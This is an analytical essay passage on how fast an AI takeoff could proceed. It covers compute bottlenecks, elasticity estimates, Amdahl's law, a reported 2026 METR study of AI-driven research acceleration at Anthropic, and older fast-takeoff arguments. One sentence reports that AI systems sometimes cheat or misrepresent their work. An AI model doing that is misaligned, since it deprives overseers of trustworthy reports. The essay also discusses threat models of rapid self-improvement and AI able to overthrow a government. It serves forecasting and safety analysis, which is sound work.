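Davidson doubts that we can infer much about AI research from a figure for factories. Economists usually estimate the elasticity from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two. With twice the labour, the formula gives a speed-up of 1.41 at an elasticity of 1 and 1.38 at 0.71, a difference too small to notice in messy data. With 900 times the labour, the same two elasticities give speed-ups of 30 and 4.8.

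The factory estimates also describe adding more workers of the same kind, whereas an AI workforce would become smarter and faster as well as larger. Estimates that cover longer periods tend to be higher. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that this is because firms eventually invent production methods that suit whatever they have plenty of. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their own work in days or weeks.

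Davidson's main objection is that a low elasticity implies too low a ceiling on the speed of software progress. At 0.71, a company with an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress less than six times faster than today, and he thinks any ceiling below ten is implausible. Such researchers could make the savings that *AI 2027* expects from smaller, better-designed experiments and from stopping failed ones early, and could also make every piece of software the experiments use more efficient.

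AI researchers who are short of computing power can run smaller experiments, an option with no equivalent in a washing-machine factory. They may also be able to improve AI in ways that need few experiments, such as building better tools around an existing model. If any of these approaches works well enough, researchers can switch to it.

Davidson concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, which corresponds to an elasticity between 0.83 and 1. He says the choice within this range makes little difference until AI labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. But it affects the length of takeoff much sooner. With 900 times the labour, nine years of progress takes 7 months at one end of his range and 21 months at the other.

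Overall, he estimates a 10% to 40% chance that effective compute grows at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. This is a rough judgement, based largely on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant help. Still, even a prominent advocate of the idea of a software explosion thinks a shortage of computing power may well prevent one.

### What four companies' spending shows

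Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity for AI research directly. They collected 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If companies can easily replace labour with computing power, they should have bought much more computing power per employee.

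The estimated elasticity of substitution between computing power and labor was 2.58, so a 10% rise in wages relative to the price of computing power went with about 28% more computing power per employee. With an elasticity this high, scarce computing power would hardly be a bottleneck.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a second model, in which researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest training run. Those runs have grown so quickly that the price of one such experiment has risen faster than wages, even though each calculation has become cheaper. In this model, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. This elasticity can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

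Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing power at most companies, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing power, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of large experiments each company could run constant, so the second estimate depends entirely on how staff numbers changed. Whitfill and Wu warn that it "could be badly wrong".

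The first estimate also falls to 1.49 with only the data since 2020, and to 0.89 with a different calculation of the price of computing power. Whitfill and Wu describe these results as similar to their main ones, but 0.89 is below 1, where a ceiling appears.

They also worked out when software progress would accelerate without limit. Their growth equation is:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the quality of the software, F combines labour and computing power, θ sets the scale, and λ again allows for duplicated work. If φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement gets harder to find as software improves. With γ as the weight on computing power, the conditions are:

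| Elasticity | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
| Below 1 | φ > 1 |

If the elasticity is above 1, the condition is the usual one, that the returns to research, r, exceed 1. If it is below 1, F reaches its ceiling, so progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers would then have been enough to cause an explosion.

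These conditions concern the very long run. With an elasticity of 0.83, for example, progress would eventually stop accelerating, but it could first become many times faster than it is today. A takeoff could end within two years without meeting the mathematical definition of an explosion.

### Do experiments have to grow with the frontier?

Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ because they use different definitions of an experiment. If researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed size, better software both provides more AI labour and lets the same chips run more experiments. Davidson thinks this undermines the bottleneck argument, which treats the supply of experiments as fixed.

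If experiments have to be close to the size of the largest models, this second benefit disappears. If a new method makes training twice as efficient, the company can run a given experiment on half as many chips, but its best model also becomes more advanced, and its experiments then have to use similarly advanced models. Buying more chips doesn't help either if the company uses them for a larger training run.

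Davidson replies that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years. If such experiments were essential, software progress should have slowed, but it didn't. This is good evidence against an elasticity of zero but weaker evidence against a figure like 0.7, because the number of researchers grew at the same time and could have partly made up for the drop in experiments.

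Other evidence suggests that small experiments miss many of the most important improvements. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the algorithms that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and check. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), James Tillman and Davidson discuss two examples: the Transformer and "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of a model for each word. Both help only at large scale, so an AI researcher limited to small experiments could have tested either and discarded it. Anthropic's Claude agents had a similar problem when their method for supervising stronger models did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

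Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Tadepalli uses in his estimates, retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the results to the largest training runs. Between 2012 and 2023, the innovations they studied made training about 6,900 times more efficient. Changes whose benefit depends on scale accounted for a factor of 2,700, and everything else accounted for a factor of only 2.6.

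A 2.6-fold gain over 11 years is about 9% a year. If software improved at that rate with hardware fixed, speeding up research 30-fold would make software about 13 times more efficient in a year, not much more than the tenfold gain that Davidson and Houlden count as one ordinary year of progress. This is an extreme case, because a company with a large fixed stock of chips could still discover new methods that improve efficiency at the size of model it already trains. But the calculation shows how much forecasts of a short takeoff depend on software progress that happened while companies were buying more chips.

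The same uncertainty dominates Tadepalli's results. In his model, which leaves out experiments, chips are scarce because the company needs them to run its AI researchers, and more efficient software lets it run more researchers. In 80% of his simulations, efficiency is a tighter limit than the share of research tasks that AI can do. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

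Tadepalli combines Gundlach and colleagues' low figure with three estimates that are at least ten times higher. Using the low figure alone would cut his estimate of the returns on efficiency from 1.07 to about 0.1, far below the 1 needed for an explosion.

### Amdahl's law and *AI 2027*

The part of a job you can't speed up limits how fast the whole job can go, a rule known in computer engineering as Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s) times faster.

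Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 80 days of thinking and coding and 20 days of experiments. If AI makes the thinking and coding a thousand times faster, the project still takes just over 20 days. That is about a fivefold speed-up, and a cleverer AI can't improve on it by thinking faster.

Critics have used this argument against the higher multipliers in *AI 2027*. For research to go 250 times faster, the whole 100-day project would have to take less than ten hours. At 2,000 times faster, it would take 72 minutes. Even a few minor tasks that stayed at human speed would make either speedup impossible.

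By Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition, a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) never has to wait for a human, which rules out the version of the objection in which humans are the bottleneck. But this also makes a SAR harder to build. If some part of research is unusually difficult to automate, getting from a superhuman coder to a SAR takes longer, and the four years of human work that the forecast allows for that step may be too little.

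The experiments remain, but Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that better researchers need less experimental work to make the same progress. In the example, a 25-fold speed-up requires the AI to learn as much from a fifth of the experiments, or four days' worth. A 250-fold speed-up requires a fiftieth, and a 2,000-fold speed-up a four-hundredth.

The step from 25 to 250 extrapolates from their survey about median and top human researchers, but nobody has observed a researcher that far above the best human. Amdahl's law therefore doesn't refute the forecast, but it shows how much the forecast depends on AI becoming far better than any human at choosing experiments.

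Tadepalli's model contains a milder version of the same law for the period when people still do some of the research. If AI could do half of all research tasks and its labour were unlimited, Amdahl's law would let research go at most twice as fast. Tadepalli assumes that extra work on one task can partly make up for less work on another, and his central estimate raises that limit to about six times as fast. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the limit would be 10 times under Amdahl's law and about 370 times under Tadepalli's model. So a few tasks left for humans need not slow takeoff much if other work can partly replace them.

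### An experiment that could settle it

Anson Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that better statistics on past progress won't resolve the dispute. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and measuring how much each group improves an AI system. They also want tests of how often improvements found in small training runs carry over to large ones. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure the elasticity.

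The most informative design would combine these ideas and also vary the amount of labour. Several groups would get the same number of chips for experiments, but the second would have ten times as many AI agents as the first, and the third a hundred times as many. The company would then test each group's best method in a training run close to the size of the company's largest.

| AI labour | Speed-up if the elasticity is 1 | Speed-up if it is 0.71 |
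|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 100 times | 10 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 4.8 |

With ten times the labour, the two predictions are close enough for noise to hide the difference, but with a hundred times they differ by more than a factor of two. AI agents make a test at that scale possible, whereas no company could have hired a hundred times as many human researchers for it. The final large run is essential because a group could otherwise do well by finding tricks that only help small models.

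Testing a method at the frontier would also be very expensive. Ho and Whitfill note that it requires enough computing power for a frontier training run, which only a few companies have. Tillman and Davidson think that data those companies already have could settle much of the debate, and they argue for publishing it.

### Kokotajlo and Erdil in November 2026

Kokotajlo and Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, discussed their disagreement on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. According to Patel's summary in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%.

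Their dispute about duration concerns what happens after AI can do AI research. Erdil says they mainly disagree about whether AI could make something like ten years of progress in six months with a fixed pool of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. That is twenty times the normal pace, which requires an elasticity above about 0.8 under the formula above. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to expect such rapid progress. Kokotajlo thinks progress would probably accelerate a lot, and that as it did, weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data would disappear fairly quickly.

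They also disagree about dates. Kokotajlo thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, which is earlier than his April 2025 estimate for remote work of roughly 20 years, or about 2045.

The headline odds mix two disputes, over when AI research will be automated and how soon an explosion would follow. If Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance of automated AI research before 2029, and a 70% chance that an explosion would then follow in time, his combined odds would be 56%. Erdil could reach 20% by accepting the 80% but giving the explosion only a 25% chance, or by accepting the 70% but giving early automation only a 29% chance. In the first case he would expect a much longer takeoff than Kokotajlo, and in the second only a later one.

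In a 2025 essay, Erdil expected AI to automate much of the economy before AI progress sped up. He expected the rapid economic growth that followed to supply far more chips and data. If AI research becomes fully automated only then, a takeoff measured from that point could still be short, because most of the delay would come before it began.

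## What does the acceleration measured in 2026 say about takeoff?

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about the speed-up that would follow full automation of AI research, which nobody has seen yet. In autumn 2026, outsiders got their first close look at a smaller speed-up that had already started. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. Several forecasters responded by moving their expected start of takeoff much closer, but the estimate is weaker evidence about how long takeoff would last than about when it would start.

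### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the study, and they worked inside Anthropic from August to October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free.

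The data included scores for models that Anthropic had never released. These scores matter because a company can use a model in its own research long before the public hears of it. Brinsa explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that the team dated unreleased models by the day they became available to most employees.

METR's main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. After October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

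That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about the distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this might be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

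The figure of "about twice" applies only to well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Some of the team disagreed with the conclusion. The figure also draws on evidence that the public can't see. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. That information would help most in forecasting how long a takeoff would last.

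METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other factors played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that AI now let them try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

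In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the company's private central estimate was just below two, and that METR calculated a similar figure, 1.97, from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

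### A steeper line or a single jump?

A company can make two years of progress in one year without any feedback loop. It might find one very good idea or start training much larger models, then continue at its old pace from a higher level.

The public data fit that story fairly well. Mythos, a larger family of Claude models, scored well above its predecessors. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single step. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out because they kept improving at the faster rate. Adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

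The extra progress in 2026 could still be a mixture of a one-off gain and a lasting acceleration. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, replots METR's chart and finds that a jump at Mythos, followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one, also fits the points well. If that reading is right, the lasting acceleration is smaller than the headline figure.

Another explanation is reasoning training, in which a model practises long chains of thought and learns from whether they reach the right answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and attributed it to reasoning models. The blogger nostalgebraist, in a November comment on the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when it introduced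 such models. Nobody credited coding agents with that, because the agents of the time were too weak. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor, but not until late 2025, so perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit later.

This is the best alternative explanation, and the public evidence can't exclude it. It also fits METR's view that AI was not the main cause at first. METR's claim is about why progress was still fast a year later, and the evidence for it is redacted. In 2027, Anthropic's line should stay straight at its new slope if reasoning training caused the change, but keep getting steeper as the AI improves if AI caused most of it.

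### From twice as fast to 1.7 times

The AI Futures Project needed the part of the acceleration that comes from AI, because only that part feeds back on itself. Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI alone would make progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical pace. Simple arithmetic gives nearly the same answer. If progress is twice as fast and AI supplies 80% of the increase, AI alone would make it 1.8 times as fast if the causes add, or 1.74 times (2 to the power of 0.8) if they multiply.

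The group reckoned that this was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Its newer model had also badly underestimated the speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even the model's most aggressive version, which used Kokotajlo's settings, had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November 2026 below 4%. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) had pushed the automation of coding three to five years later than the old forecast, in large part because it expected less help from AI before full automation, which is what METR had measured. Ryan Greenblatt was also surprised, because he had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

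A 1.7-fold speed-up of progress is a much larger effect than making every employee 1.7 times as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from progress to labour. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version.)

Part of normal progress comes from buying more chips, and AI had not sped that part up. Software therefore has to improve more than twice as fast for total progress to double. Cotra estimates perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Lifland's growth rates give a similar result. In an ordinary year, hardware contributes 0.65 orders of magnitude and software 0.8, for a total of 1.45. Doubling that total while hardware stays at 0.65 requires 2.25 from software, 2.8 times the usual amount. For total progress to be 1.7 times as fast, software has to improve 2.3 times as fast.

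If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, as in Greenblatt's calculation, labour has to grow by the square of the speed-up in software progress. Allowing for uncertainty about the earlier steps, Cotra estimates that doubling the pace of progress takes four to nine times as much labour. After several months at the faster pace, researchers have used up the easier ideas sooner, so keeping up that pace takes even more labour. Cotra's final guess is about ten times as much labour.

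Such a gain is like giving each researcher ten days of working time per calendar day, which would help much more than giving them ten times as many colleagues.

In informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic's employees gave a similar number, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already objected to Anthropic's use of a staff survey, citing its sample size, its coarse questions and how hard it is for people to judge such things. The match with Cotra's tenfold guess is encouraging, but the range around each number is wide enough to make a match easy.

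Earlier estimates differed widely on how much labour would have to increase to double the pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates an increase of about five times, and the AI Futures Model about eight. Anthropic had estimated that it would take roughly ten times the gain it was then seeing, or about 40 times. If the true figure were 40, scarce computing power would be a severe bottleneck, and even a vast AI workforce might not shorten takeoff to months. The autumn figures support the lower estimates, provided the employees' self-reports are not badly wrong.

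### New dates for the start

METR's estimate was the biggest reason for the group's November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027, with a 35% to 65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most aggressive of the forecasters, had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The November forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

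The group supported the change with several simple extrapolations and with a version of its full model that kept only the simulations matching METR's estimate.

| Method | What it extends into the future | Date for SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent pace of progress, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Labour speed-up | Exponential growth in how much staff say AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
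| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Speed-up per index point | The growing benefit of each extra point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | Superintelligence in about a year, if software alone can sustain an explosion | Sometime in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

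Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, an average of five percentage points a month. At that rate, the share would reach 100% in November 2027. But companies presumably hand over the easiest work first, so the last quarter of the work could take much longer to automate than the first. On the other hand, AI doing more of the research would tend to speed up automation.

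The case looks stronger than it is because most of these dates fall within a year of each other. They all rely on data from the same company over the same few months, and several depend directly on METR's estimate or on employees' reports. If the true AI-driven speed-up is 1.2, several of the dates would move later together.

The filtered model's date for SAR also depends on how fast the speed-up has recently grown. When the group required simulations to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 as well as 1.7 in November, SAR came later than February 2027. Simulations that only had to match the November figure had usually accelerated even faster between those months.

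Mowshowitz, who had already expected rapid progress, made a smaller revision. In his November survey of these forecasts, he put the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and said he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

Paul Christiano, long known for arguing that takeoff would be gradual, said in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026) that the chance of superintelligence within a year was about one in three if developers do not slow down. His main worry was the growing automation of AI research. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano thought it urgent to find out whether AI able to overthrow a government was three, six or twelve months away.

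Christiano's one-in-three forecast depends on both when takeoff starts and how long it lasts. For superintelligence to exist by November 2027, AI has to automate AI research and then improve enormously within the same twelve months. If full automation came halfway through, takeoff from that point would have to last six months or less. Someone who gave full automation a 50% chance of coming in time would need to give superintelligence a two-thirds chance of following by the deadline to get one in three overall. So the forecast implies a substantial chance of a short takeoff, though METR measured nothing that happens after full automation.

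### Slower progress elsewhere

OpenAI's record gives less support to a feedback loop. By nostalgebraist's reading, OpenAI's scores have climbed in a roughly straight line since the pace changed in 2024, and Anthropic is now moving faster. Yet OpenAI also uses AI heavily. Chan and colleagues cite its report that agents help to train, evaluate and secure future models. If agents were already driving a strong loop there, the line should have begun to bend upwards. But the public data are sparse, and Anthropic's acceleration looked smaller before METR added the unreleased models.

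Before METR published its estimate, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI was noticeably helping researchers, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. Todd also saw signs that the price of computing power might be rising, which would fit algorithms improving faster than companies can add chips.

AI still fails at parts of AI research. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 can't complete some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days, and that AI systems sometimes cheat or misrepresent their work. But in some situations, AI is already better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will succeed.

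These failures are compatible with METR's estimate. At Anthropic, people still chose most of the directions, while AI made it much easier to try them out. METR found that AI on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". In the AI Futures Model, research taste largely determines how fast progress is after coding is automated. A company could therefore double its pace through faster coding long before AI can lead the research.

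### Does narrow progress become general?

Most of the acceleration appears in tasks with clear answers, and Patel thinks that may be enough for an intelligence explosion. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) answers a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees no sign of one. Patel agrees that AI is still worse than people at almost everything they do for a living. But a computer can check many results in AI research, as it can in mathematics, so AI could become very good at this research while remaining poor at most jobs. He expects such AI to make about six years' worth of progress in one year, as much as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, and the resulting models to be far more generally capable.

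Cindy Wu objected on X that defining a good measure is most of the work. An AI told to raise a score will often do so without becoming more useful. Patel replied that researchers already have several measures that are hard to game. One is how well a model predicts text it has never seen. Others could include how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 can work out general relativity. Improvements found on one task also tend to carry over to others. Researchers invented the Transformer for translation, but it also works for images and much else.

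Patel also addressed the worry that progress depends on data from outside AI research. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the improvement than better designs. The data improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and generated synthetic text. Machine learning researchers do that work without expertise in other fields, so in principle AI could take it over.

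This is a good answer for the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It is less convincing for skills such as running a year-long project, where the result comes late and people disagree about what counts as success. Chan and colleagues see a similar difficulty in fields such as biology, where AI might have to learn from real-world results that are slow, noisy or expensive to get.

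### The same speed-up, different takeoffs

If the METR estimate is right, some of the slowest takeoffs are less likely. Davidson and Houlden's growth model takes as an input how much faster software improves when AI research is first fully automated, with a range of 2 to 32. At 2, three years' worth of progress at the ordinary pace takes almost two and a half years. If AI was already making software improve 2.3 times as fast in 2026, well before full automation, values near 2 look too low.

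The measured acceleration does much less to settle the argument about scarce computing power. If Anthropic's researchers really did have 12 times as much labour, the formula Davidson uses gives a software speed-up of 3.5 times with an elasticity of 1, where extra labour can keep making up for missing chips, and 2.6 times with an elasticity of 0.71. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 includes both figures, because it becomes about 1.4 to 3.9 when converted to the AI-driven part of software progress. A true speed-up of 3.5 could also be observed as 2.3 if ideas were getting harder to find. Yet with 900 times the labour, the same two elasticities give speed-ups of 30 and 4.8, which is the difference between a takeoff of months and one of years. The central estimate counts only against very low elasticities, such as 0.5, at which software progress could never more than double in speed, however much labour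 AI supplied.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, stresses that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This offers some reassurance to anyone forecasting 2027, but a bottleneck that appears only when labour has grown a hundredfold would not show up when it has grown twelvefold.

The change in the speed-up over time is more informative than its size, but two points fit many different trends. The AI Futures Project's figures are 1.2 for May 2026 and 1.7 for November. The speed-up could keep rising by 0.5 every six months. It could instead grow by the same factor each time, reaching 2.4 after another six months. Or the part due to AI, which grew from 0.2 to 0.7, could keep growing 3.5-fold every six months.

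The last column shows how long nine years of ordinary progress would take, starting in November 2027, if AI research became fully automated that month and the same rule continued afterwards. Nine years of ordinary progress is roughly the distance to superintelligence in Davidson and Houlden's model.

| How the pace grows every six months | Pace in November 2027 | Progress made in the year to then | Time for the next nine years of progress |
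|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by 0.5 | 2.7 times | 2.2 years | 28 months |
| Multiplies by 1.42 | 3.4 times | 2.5 years | 18 months |
| AI's part multiplies by 3.5 | 9.6 times | 4.1 years | 6 months |

All three rules fit the past equally well and start takeoff on the same day, but the longest takeoff lasts more than four times as long as the shortest. Cotra warns that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. This assumes that acceleration compounds, as in the fastest of these cases. Full automation could also break the pattern, either speeding progress up by removing the last human delays or slowing it down by running into a shortage of chips.

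Another year of data would distinguish between the three rules, if researchers can still measure the pace. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning the best models score near the maximum. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure.

An earlier start could lengthen the period that follows. AI that speeds up research in 2026 and 2027 uses up easy improvements that a fully automated workforce would otherwise have found in its first weeks. It also starts takeoff before companies have built the data centres they plan for later years, so there are fewer chips for experiments. The AI Futures Model suggests the opposite, because it assumes that conditions that speed up gains in coding ability also tend to speed up gains in research taste. METR's published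 figures can't show which effect is larger, since Anthropic removed the estimates of algorithmic progress that would help to compare them.

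## Why do some people expect a takeoff of days or weeks?

People who expect a takeoff of days or weeks argue that AI near human level could improve abruptly for one of three reasons. Someone might find a new idea that provides most of the remaining progress, the AI might have a huge number of spare computers to use at once, or it might get better at improving itself much faster than improvements get harder to find. These arguments are older than METR's 2026 data and don't depend on it. Even the steepest extrapolation from that data leaves about six months between full automation of AI research and superintelligence.

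### Effort divided by resistance

The best-known version of the argument is in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Takeoff there starts when a machine matches an ordinary adult who has access to books and computers, and ends when it is vastly more capable than all of humanity combined. In between, its speed depends on two things:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

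Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the machine, and recalcitrance is how hard the machine is to improve.

Bostrom expected the effort to grow, at first because a human-level machine would attract money and researchers. Later the machine would pass a "crossover", after which it would do more to improve itself than people do, so every gain in its ability would also add to the effort. If recalcitrance stayed constant, the machine's intelligence would then grow exponentially, and Bostrom thought it might double within seconds if the machine needed no new equipment.

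Recalcitrance might also be low around human level. If only one insight is missing, finding it could take AI from below human level to far above it in one step. A machine that reads with a ten-year-old's understanding, but at computer speed, could absorb the Library of Congress within weeks. People may also overestimate the gap in intelligence between a dull person and Einstein, which is small on a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees. AI that took decades to get from a mouse's level to a dull person's might therefore pass Einstein's within a month.

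Bostrom's worked example is much slower than this. He supposes that people's effort, c, stays constant, and that recalcitrance falls in proportion as the machine's capability, I, rises:

dI/dt = (c + I) × I

He chooses c so that capability doubles every 18 months while people do all the work. At the crossover, I equals c. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, the one after it 4.7, and capability grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months. In the last month, it rises from about 25 times its crossover level to more than a thousand times. The takeoff lasts less than a month if the clock starts at the beginning of that month, and a year and a half if it starts at the crossover.

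The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, notes in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that Bostrom offered such equations only as illustrations. Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one. He also defined "fast" inconsistently, stopping at days in one chapter and including weeks in the next.

The Library of Congress example now looks weak. Commenters on *Superintelligence 6* asked why a machine that reads so quickly wouldn't have read most of the internet before reaching human level, and for the same reason they expected developers to use up spare hardware early. Companies later trained language models on much of the internet while the models were still far below human level.

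### What an AI gets back from thinking about itself

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at MIRI, put the question in economic terms in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), asking how much extra ability an AI gains when it uses its existing ability to improve itself.

He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Its behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons arrived late, and without them k would have been below 1. If the neutrons that arrived immediately had alone given a k of 1.0006, their number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

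The speed of a chain reaction depends on both how long each round takes and how much it adds. An AI that needs a new chip factory for each improvement has to wait years between rounds, while one that can rewrite its own code or rent more servers hardly has to wait at all. Yudkowsky used the reactor to explain the question, not as evidence about AI.

His evidence came partly from human evolution. If each gain in intelligence were exponentially harder than the last, later steps should have taken evolution far longer than earlier ones. But the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. The later step also did not require an enormous brain, since ours is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's.

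The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. When evolution made its wiring more efficient, our ancestors could have saved energy by keeping the same ability with a smaller brain. Their brains grew instead, which suggests that better wiring made additional brain tissue more valuable. Evolution made these improvements by blind trial and error, and Yudkowsky expected an AI that understood its own design to do much better.

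Computer chess offers evidence both for and against a fast takeoff. Each doubling of computing power adds only a fixed number of rating points, so returns on hardware diminish. But better software has brought large gains. IBM's Deep Blue had a rating of about 2,700 and performed 11.8 billion operations a second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 with 2.4 billion, about a fifth as many. With a gap of 500 points, the stronger player should score about 95% of the available points in a match.

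These examples are good evidence that intelligence can improve without exponentially growing resources, but weak evidence for a takeoff of weeks, because evolution took millions of years and chess programmers took about a decade. Yudkowsky's simplest calculation, which he did not treat as a forecast, also gives years. If computers double in speed every 18 months, and the engineers who design them are themselves programs running on those computers, successive doublings take 18 months, 9 months, 4.5 months and so on, adding up to three years.

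He based his case for higher speeds on physics. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, and he argued that a mind could run a million times faster than ours, doing a year's thinking in 31 seconds. Such speeds may be possible eventually, but recent forecasts assume that the first AI researchers will think ten to sixty times faster than people.

### A month, or an hour

In a debate about takeoff (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky wrote that AI that is mediocre at improving itself might arrive only a month, or possibly an hour, before AI that is great at it.

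He reached this conclusion by comparing AI with human history. People took about 10,000 years to go from being poor at improving their own mental tools to being barely able to build AI. That is about 0.2% of the five million years of evolution that separate *Australopithecus* from us. If AI took 40 years to cover the same ground, 0.2% of that time would be about a month. But this treats AI development as a speeded-up copy of evolution, and there is no particular reason why it should be.

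Yudkowsky's stronger argument compares humans with chimpanzees. A fairly small number of genetic changes separates the two, yet humans build spacecraft and chimpanzees don't. So for some designs, a small change must produce a huge gain in general ability. Evolution could not then make the human brain a hundred times larger. But a company that found an equivalent change in software could add a hundred times as many chips, and he thought it might run some of the AI's thoughts 10,000 times as fast.

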